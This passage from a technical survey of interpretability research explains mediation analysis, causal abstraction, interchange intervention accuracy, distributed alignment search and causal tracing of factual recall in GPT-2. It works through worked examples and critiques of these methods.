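But measuring effects as a ratio could produce such a gap even if the components don't amplify one another. The logarithm of the he/she ratio is the logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, if ten independent components each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 on its own, and these effects sum to 6. Together, the components multiply the ratio by about 110, for an effect of 109. The contrast between 4.0 and 112.3 is therefore weak evidence of synergy, and comparing effects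 in logits would be a better test.

The same arithmetic could explain why the heads looked independent. Their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Effects on Winobias are small, and when ratios are close to 1, multiplying them gives nearly the same result as adding the separate effects. For example, two components that each multiply the ratio by 1.05 have a joint effect of 0.1025, compared with a sum of 0.10.

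This also makes it less surprising that, for the heads, the total effect roughly equalled the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues had not expected this in such a nonlinear network. They show that the equality is exact if swapping the head changes $y$ by the same amount in the edited and the unedited sentence, and they checked this condition across heads and examples in Winobias. A straight line fitted to the two changes had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance, so the condition holds fairly well, at least for small effects. For all the neurons together, the equality is trivial because there is no remaining direct path.

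Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right at test time, gave results for attention heads similar to GPT-2's. Results from masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa matched less closely. These models learn to fill in blanks and don't directly assign a probability to a continuation of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six ways of scoring the continuations. In the large version of BERT, a few heads dominated under one scoring method but not under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. Vig and colleagues reasonably suspect that the scoring explains the disagreement with GPT-2, but they didn't test this.

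They also report that larger versions of the masked models generally have larger total effects. This is mostly true on Winobias, but in their figures for the professions, the total effect falls from 29.6 in RoBERTa base to 1.8 in RoBERTa large, with a similar decline from the smallest BERT to the largest.

### Measuring an effect and testing a variable

Vig's group and Geiger's group both copied activations from one run into another. Vig's group did this to measure how much of an input change's effect on the output passes through a component, while Geiger's group did it to test whether a component plays the role of a named variable, such as *lexrel*, in a stated algorithm.

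In the network that adds three numbers, the base input 1, 2, 4 gives 7 and the source input 5, 3, 1 gives 9, so the total effect, as a plain difference, is 2. Giving a component that carries $a+b$ its source value while keeping the base input gives 8+4 = 12, an indirect effect of 5. Changing the input while holding that component at its base value gives 3+1 = 4, a direct effect of −3. Because the network is linear, the two effects sum to the total of 2. The indirect effect is larger than the total, so it is misleading to treat it as a share of the total. An output of 11 or 13 would also mean a large indirect effect, but only 12 fits the hypothesis that the component carries $a+b$.

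Mediation analysis needs no hypothesis about the algorithm, so a researcher can go through every head or neuron and rank them, as Vig and colleagues did. However, the ranking doesn't show what the top components represent. Testing a named variable, by contrast, can only examine algorithms that someone has thought of. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about assumptions also asked about treatments with more than two values, such as how one would identify a neuron that encodes one topic out of 20. A mediation analysis can compare topics in pairs, but it gives a separate effect for each pair and doesn't explain what connects them, whereas a variable with 20 possible values predicts the outcome of every swap.

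Mueller and colleagues accordingly treat verifying a hypothesis and localising a behaviour as separate goals with separate standards of success. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, also describes two strands of research and places activation patching and causal tracing in the same strand as Vig's work. The two strands are closer mathematically, because in the theory of Geiger and colleagues, mediation analysis is the case where the stated algorithm is a chain from input to mediator to output. The hypothesis tested is then that a set of neurons carries the entire effect, whatever those neurons represent.

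### Subject-verb agreement

The next study to use the framework, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), examined grammar, where there is a right answer, instead of bias. The researchers switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural and measured the ratio of the model's probabilities for the wrong and right verb forms. Their prompts covered six sentence structures. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In others, adverbs or a phrase with a second noun come between them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". When subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, far above those for gender.

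In their main result, Finlayson and colleagues found that the largest indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL kept rising towards the top layers when the verb came right after the subject. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They infer that these models have two mechanisms for agreement. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures, which they attribute to its training on many word orders.

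The two patterns may be due more to the path information takes through the model than to two learned mechanisms. Suppose the swap takes place at the subject, as it did at the profession word in the gender study. If the verb comes next, the model predicts it from that same position, so a swap in the last layer directly affects the output. If other words intervene, the model predicts the verb from a later position. Attention heads must already have moved the information there, so a swap at the subject in the last layer has no effect. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, never from the subject's, which could explain its single pattern equally well.

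Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons ranked in the top 5% of a layer for each structure. The overlap was greater between structures that are more similar grammatically, most clearly at layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. This is better evidence that the model reuses components, because it compares individual neurons, not just layers. They found no consistent results for attention heads. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of heads across constructions as largely unexplored by causal methods.

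## Testing a whole algorithm against a network, from 2021

The 2020 experiment on BERT tested one variable, *lexrel*, at one location. Most algorithms have several variables, and a network that follows such an algorithm should represent each of them somewhere. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues extended the interchange intervention to test whether a network does this. They based the test on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal system accurately summarises a more complex one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes the approach as "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

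### From one variable to an algorithm

The method has three steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An algorithm for adding three numbers might compute $a+b$, keep a copy of $c$, and then add the two.
2. Align each variable with a location in the network. The inputs and the output match up automatically, but the researcher has to search for places that could hold $a+b$ and $c$.
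3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, for many pairs of inputs, and compare the outputs.

Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $N$ into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm $A$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I$,

$$\tau(N_I(x)) = A_{\tau(I)}(\tau(x))$$

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. Nobody can try every possible vector, so in practice the interventions use only values that the network produces on other inputs.

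### Sentences with several quantifiers

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to the hardest version of their 2019 inference task, by then called Multiply Quantified NLI. In one example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread". A fine-tuned BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly. BERT without pretraining labelled about 49% correctly, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word, labelled 46.3%.

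Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned something like the composition tree behind the sentences. They wrote 13 simpler algorithms instead of testing the full tree at once. Each algorithm computes one intermediate relation from the tree, then works out the answer in a single step. For each one, they tried dozens of locations in BERT, using the million ordered pairs formed from 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly.

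As in 2020, they looked for the largest clique, a set of examples in which every swap has the predicted result. This time the clique had to include at least one pair for which the algorithm predicted a change of answer, so a location with no effect could no longer pass.

The best result was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" in the premise and "idea" in the hypothesis. At layer 4, above the premise's object adjective, BERT behaved as the algorithm for this relation predicts on a set of 383 examples, or 38.3%. The LSTM's largest set for the same relation had 7 examples. Across all 13 algorithms, BERT's figures ranged from 5.5% to 38.3% and the LSTM's from 0.4% to 2.5%.

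The networks clearly differ, but it is less clear which variable BERT computes. Requiring only one changed answer in a clique of 383 is a weak requirement. Geiger and colleagues also tried variants that added a word to the noun-phrase comparison or removed one or two. None did better than the original, but adding the premise's subject noun gave 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer, and adding its verb gave 35.6%. The experiment is good evidence that BERT combines roughly these words at this point, but weak evidence for this exact combination.

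### Interchange intervention accuracy

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues preferred cliques because the algorithm matches the network exactly within one, whereas a simple count of matches had no theoretical grounding. They later developed a theory of approximate abstraction that supplied it, and the count became the usual measure. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. With one variable $V$, one location $L$ and a set of inputs $X$,

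$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \,\in X} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

where $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A tiny network from the 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues is small enough to score by hand. It computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false, from two hidden values:

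$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries $p$. After a swap, the algorithm should then return "$p$ from the source and $q$ from the base". These are the network's answers for all 16 swaps of $h_1$:

| Base $(p, q)$ | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
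|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | false | false | true | false (algorithm: true) |
| (1, 0) | false | false | false | false |
| (1, 1) | false | false | true | true |

Fifteen of the 16 answers match, so the IIA is about 94%. In the one failure, the source supplies $h_1 = 0.60$ and the base keeps $h_2 = 0.94$. Their sum is 1.54, which is less than 1.8.

The score of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a component with no effect at all would score 75%. The algorithm predicts a change of answer in only four of the 16 swaps, so such a component would get the other 12 right. $h_1$ gets three of those four right. An IIA is hard to interpret without the score that an irrelevant component would get on the same inputs.

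### Rotating before swapping

The network does keep $p$ and $q$ separate, but each hidden value mixes the two. If we rotate the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees, we recover exactly $p$ and $q$ as the new coordinates. We can then swap the first coordinate, rotate forward again and run the rest of the network. In the case that failed, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", and all 16 swaps now match.

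Larger networks can mix variables in the same way. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values it receives, so it can read a variable from a combination of many neurons as easily as from one. Ordinary training doesn't require a separate neuron for each variable, and one neuron may contribute to several. Swapping whole neurons then transfers parts of several variables at once.

For a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 study, learns it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors from the base and source runs, and let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinates without changing lengths or angles. The researcher sets aside a block of the rotated coordinates, $Y_1$, for the variable and leaves the rest in $Y_0$. The swap is

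$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\Big(\text{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \text{Proj}_{Y_1}(R\,h_s)\Big)$$

where $\text{Proj}$ keeps the coordinates in one block and sets the others to zero. For an algorithm with several variables, each gets its own block and can take its value from a different source.

To train $R$, the researcher runs the algorithm with the same swap and uses its output as the target:

$$\min_R \sum_{b,\,s} \text{CE}\big(N_{\text{swap}}(b, s),\; A_{\text{swap}}(b, s)\big)$$

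CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that plays no part in the algorithm.

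Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. DAS found this algorithm in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, with chance at about 50%. The directions for "the first pair is equal" did not break down into a representation of the individual objects, unlike the directions for *lexrel* in BERT. These scores may be somewhat too high because they come from the same examples used to train the rotation.

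The study also ran DAS on untrained networks. With small hidden layers, DAS did no better than chance, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But in a wide enough network, the search has plenty of random structure to exploit.

### Price tags in Alpaca

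Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. They gave the model a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount lay between the two prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many rotated coordinates each variable needs, which previously took a separate search.

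They compared four algorithms. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not tell them apart.

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two prices as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

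The two algorithms that compare the amount with a boundary clearly fit the network best. One is a less detailed version of the other, so both can be correct. The variables seem to form around layer 10, shortly after the model has processed the amount, and each takes up 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

The rotation has 16.8 million entries, so it could easily have overfitted. The best evidence against this is that it transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with the price range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, where it scored 0.94. It scored 0.95 when they tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The rotation for both boundaries scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the prompt, and also when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

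On an untrained LLaMA, by contrast, Boundless DAS reached at most 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer. It could also make that network favour "dog" and "give", words unrelated to prices. The score fell to zero on every transfer test. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Alpaca compares the amount with the boundaries, although other algorithms that make the same comparisons could fit equally well.

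### A swap through a dormant pathway

When DAS finds a direction that changes the answer as predicted, has it found something that the network uses? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it may not have. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output only if the source and base differ along $v$ and later layers respond to a change along $v$. But the difference can come from one part of $v$ and the response from an unrelated part.

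The toy network from Makelov and colleagues turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies them by the output weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is always $x$ and comes only from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant.

We can also swap along a direction that combines the first two values equally, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. With base input 1 and source input 5, this changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third value would give the same output, but here the third value has not changed. Instead, the difference in the disconnected first value has raised the dormant second value to 2, which no input could do.

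An MLP layer has many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect using prompts that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to the other person, so the correct next word is "Mary". They trained DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, and, separately, the residual stream just after that layer. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the names. A 100% reduction makes the two logits equal, and a larger one gives the wrong name the higher logit.

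| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the output by itself, eliminates most of the effect. In the residual stream, where they defined the disconnected part as whatever the three main name-copying heads cannot read, removing it makes little difference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is their most persuasive result, because finding a direction that exists even in a random MLP is little evidence of what the trained one has learned.

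Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule out that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that the swap separates them. They think this is unlikely, because their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be strange if all of those MLPs were involved.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and finding this reveals a fact about the network. They also note that the MLP swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. A logit measure can show a large effect even when behaviour stays the same. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5%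 to 50.25% closes about half the logit gap.

This is a fair defence of IIA, but anyone who ranks components by logit difference could still be misled. Several components often share a task, as Makelov and colleagues note, and three with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer.

The reply is more convincing about another experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce the source's answer, so its success is not evidence of a general variable. The experiment with names does not have this weakness, because they tested it on new names and sentence templates.

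Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a faulty test, because in the toy network it rejects even the third hidden value. With inputs 1 and 5, they calculate that the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length 1. The formula for a swap requires length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives 5 again. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network's output responds to only one direction in the hidden space, and what remains of each vector lies along it. The test therefore can't separate a good direction from a bad one here, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. This problem is much less limiting in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

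The two groups agree more than their language suggests. Both found the name-position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where swaps changed the answer about 70% to 75% of the time, and neither found a usable signal in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything earlier layers have added at that position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

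### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty: a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

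- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable a place.
- The network solves the task.

Such a map exists, roughly, because every input produces a distinct activation, so a complicated enough map can determine which input produced an activation and give the value the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation. Some activation always produces the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can return that one. The map then works like a giant lookup table, and the match provides no information about how the network computes its answer.

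Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, since the proof shows only that one exists. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. With the more powerful maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the map. It exceeded 80% even in an untrained network. For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% with every map, probably because none of the maps was powerful enough.

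They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single inner variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

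### Restricting the map

A rotation applies the same linear operation to every activation, so it can't look up individual inputs. This makes it possible again for the test to fail. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, even those before learning began, while the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own progress, as a useful test's score should.

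Linearity is not a complete safeguard, however. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. The rise in IIA for very wide untrained networks suggests the same. A linear map should therefore also have to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed, just as the rotation for the untrained LLaMA had failed on new prompts. Alpaca's rotation passed this kind of test, so the price-tag result is stronger evidence than its IIA alone would suggest.

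A search restricted to rotations may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, so a low score shows only that the search found no linear version. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, but admit they have no formal justification for the choice. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful classifier may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network.

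### Patching and causal tracing in one theory

The mathematics of causal abstraction had to change to accommodate DAS. A standard intervention overwrites a variable completely, but a swap in rotated coordinates replaces only part of what a group of neurons carries, and the rest still depends on the base input. In the 2025 journal version of their theory, Geiger and colleagues define a more general operation, the "interventional", which turns the old rule for computing a variable into a new one.

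This brings DAS into the same framework as activation patching and causal tracing. Path patching also fits this framework, since the value inserted at one component can come from a run with an earlier swap. Causal tracing is a looser test than DAS because it does not test for a named variable.

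## Meng and colleagues: tracing factual recall in GPT, 2022

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain this fact, so the model must draw it from its weights. Meng and colleagues wanted to find which hidden states matter for recalling such facts, and they worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Unlike Geiger's group, they did not start from a stated algorithm. Their experiment, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of the prompt until the model no longer predicts the answer, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

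### Three runs on one prompt

GPT-2 splits the prompt into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The first four make up the subject. The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter stores every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens. Its standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings.
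3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise, but overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. Later layers compute from the resulting mixture.

Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, repeated this example. The clean run gave "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%. With one sample of noise, this fell to 2.6%, just behind "Los" and "San". The other likely tokens, such as "Toronto" and "Chicago", also begin the names of North American cities. The model could no longer identify the landmark, but the words "is in downtown" had no noise added and still indicated that the answer was a city. Causal tracing therefore follows information about the subject, and can easily miss states that carry only information about which fact is requested.

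Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) of the noise and the indirect effect (IE) of the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In Arora's example, the total effect is 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to a hypothetical 50%, that state's indirect effect would be 0.500 − 0.026 = 0.474. Testing all seven tokens at all 48 layers takes 336 restored runs. Vig's group compared ratios, but Meng and colleagues subtract probabilities, so an effect of 8.7% here means 8.7 percentage points.

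Causal tracing is a special case of taking an activation from another run. The base input is the noisy prompt and the source input is the same prompt without noise, so every restoration is a denoising patch. A source with a different answer can show what a component carries, as the 12 did in the addition network, but restoring a clean state can only bring back the original answer. The trace could therefore look the same whether the state at "le" carries the city or carries the name "Space Needle", from which later layers compute the city.

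The first preprint of the study, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), opens with an experiment that copies a single state from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. This could change O'Neal's predicted sport to soccer. The states that had this effect lay in two separate regions of the grid, the same two found in the experiments with noise.

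### An early site and a late site

To find facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, Meng and colleagues generated continuations of prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built, and kept the cases where the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these cases and ran each with ten noise samples. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

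| What the experimenter restores | Where | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

The late site, at the last token of the prompt, is expected because restoring the final state there completely restores the clean answer. The new finding was the early site, at the last subject token, such as the "le" of "Needle". Restoring a single vector there, several tokens before the prediction, recovers nearly half of the lost probability on average.

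The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues took the most effective state at the last subject token for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11 points. (Their appendix puts the probability after restoring layer 15 at 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. It gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it fits, so the first figure is probably a slip.)

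The design of the experiment explains part of this pattern. Each token in GPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "le" is the first position with access to the whole name. Restoring its embedding leaves the noise on "The", "Space" and "Need", so the model still has little information about the name. Restoring its state near the top is too late, because the tokens after it have already drawn on the noisy version. Restoring a middle layer avoids both problems, provided that the earlier layers gather the name at that token. The peak could therefore appear even in a model that looks up the city somewhere else, and Meng and colleagues needed other experiments to find out where the lookup happens.

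### The ten-layer window

To separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of these modules instead of the whole hidden state. Restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored outputs from ten consecutive layers at a time, from $l-4$ to $l+5$, and plotted the result at layer $l$. For example, the MLP result plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22.

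The table's 6.6 and 1.6 can be compared fairly because both come from windows of ten layers, but the 8.7 comes from a single vector. Using windows also means that the traces can identify a range of layers but not a particular one. If only one MLP mattered, every window containing it would show an effect, and the plot would have a plateau ten layers wide.

A window can also exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda restored several MLPs in GPT-2 XL at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, or that the layers may perform a computation together that none can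 perform alone.

Measuring effects as changes in probability could also produce such a gap, even if the layers don't cooperate. Suppose ten layers each add 0.1 to the logit of the correct token, whose probability starts at 8.5%. One layer alone raises the probability by 0.8 points, and the ten separate effects sum to 8.1 points. All ten together raise it by 11.7 points, 1.44 times as much. But Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across measures, including the logit difference, so this probably explains only part of it. They recommend trying single layers first and using a window only if those effects are small. Later studies use windows of different sizes. For example, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 study of tracing and editing, uses five layers by default.

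For each fact, Meng and colleagues could usually find some window of MLPs that nearly restored the original prediction. The best window for each fact gave an average probability of 23.6%, compared with 19.4% for the best window of attention outputs. When the same location was used for every fact, the best MLP result was only 15.0%. Picking the best of many windows always inflates the result somewhat, but the difference also suggests that the location of the decisive window varies from fact to fact.

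### Freezing the MLPs

The second experiment tests whether a restored state needs the MLPs above it. Meng and colleagues restored the clean state at layer $l$ of the last subject token, as before, but kept every later MLP output at that token at its value from the corrupted run. For each layer $k > l$, the state at that token becomes

$$h^{(k)} = h^{(k-1)} + a^{(k)} + m_*^{(k)}$$

where $m_*^{(k)}$ is the frozen output. The attention heads can respond to the restored state, but the MLPs at that token can't.

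The restored states lost most of their effect in the low layers but kept it in the higher layers. A low-layer state therefore helps mainly because later MLPs process it, whereas a higher state already contains most of the information needed for the prediction. Meng and colleagues interpret the change as a lookup, in which the state at "le" in a low layer represents the Space Needle, the MLPs in the middle layers use this as a key to retrieve stored facts about the tower, and the state above them includes the information that leads to "Seattle".

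Two features of the test could produce a similar pattern without a lookup. First, fewer MLPs are left to freeze when the state is restored at a higher layer, so the effect of freezing has to disappear by the last layer. Second, the MLPs computed the frozen outputs from a noisy name, so these outputs may push the model towards a wrong city, and a state restored at a low layer has more of them added to it.

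Freezing attention is a useful control because both problems apply to it too. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports both versions for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Freezing the MLPs greatly reduced the effect of low-layer states, and the gap narrowed after layer 8. Freezing attention at the same token did not shift the curve in this way. This makes it much more likely that the restored state's effect depends on something specific the MLPs do. The group identified layers 3 to 8 as the critical range in GPT-J, which is within the first third of the model, so "middle" is only a loose description.

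### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, which holds that MLP modules in a range of middle layers recall facts as the model processes the last token of the subject. Each of these MLPs takes in a representation of the subject and adds some of the subject's remembered properties to the residual stream. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

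The claim about the token has the most direct support. Restoring one state at the last subject token recovers a large share of the answer's probability on average, and the 95% confidence intervals separate the peak from its surroundings. The evidence for the MLPs is also fairly good, because the restoration and freezing experiments agree. The evidence about layers is coarser, because MLP outputs were restored over a window of several layers at once.

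Causal tracing changes activations but not weights, so the traces do not show that the MLP weights store the fact. They show that certain MLP outputs help restore an answer after noise has removed it. We would expect this if those MLPs retrieved the city, but also if they turned the name into a more useful description of the subject, from which attention heads later extracted the city. Similarly, a large effect for attention outputs at the late site is consistent with heads that copy a finished answer, but also with heads that do some of the recall themselves, a possibility that later studies of recall examine.

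The idea that MLPs act as a memory came partly from earlier work by Mor Geva's group, which had described them as key-value stores. Meng and colleagues also cited a finding that swapping the order of layers in BERT does little harm. From this they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. The conjecture goes well beyond the tracing results, in which restoring a single MLP usually had almost no effect. If anything, those results suggest that training spreads a fact over several layers, although they don't rule out that one layer could hold it. To test the conjecture, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights of a single MLP with a method called ROME. Researchers later disputed whether ROME's success supports the tracing results.

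### Other ways of corrupting the subject

The last subject token is also the last token with noise on it, so it might stand out only because it marks the boundary between noisy and clean tokens. In their appendix, Meng and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the token after the subject as well. The effects became somewhat smaller, probably because the model could no longer process the rest of the question as well, but they still peaked at the last subject token, and the MLPs there remained important. This is good evidence that the boundary doesn't create the early site.

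Meng and colleagues also tried two other kinds of noise. One was Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and the other was uniform within three standard deviations of zero. Both did less damage than the original noise but still enough to trace effects. All three kinds give the model embeddings unlike those of any real word. Replacing the subject with another real subject avoids this, and Zhang and Nanda later found a much weaker MLP peak when they did so.

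Meng and colleagues also compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how sensitive the output is to each state by adding up gradients along a path. The integrated gradients maps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the MLPs. This shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is right, since a less scattered map isn't necessarily more accurate.

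### Facts that don't fit the average

Some prompts are clear exceptions to the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft developed NTFS, a file system, the MLPs at the last letter of the name are decisive, as usual. But for Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi". Restoring the state at "Electric" can even make the correct answer less likely. These exceptions make sense because the first word already identifies the company. They suggest that the model looks up a subject once it has processed enough of the name, which is usually at the last token but can be earlier.

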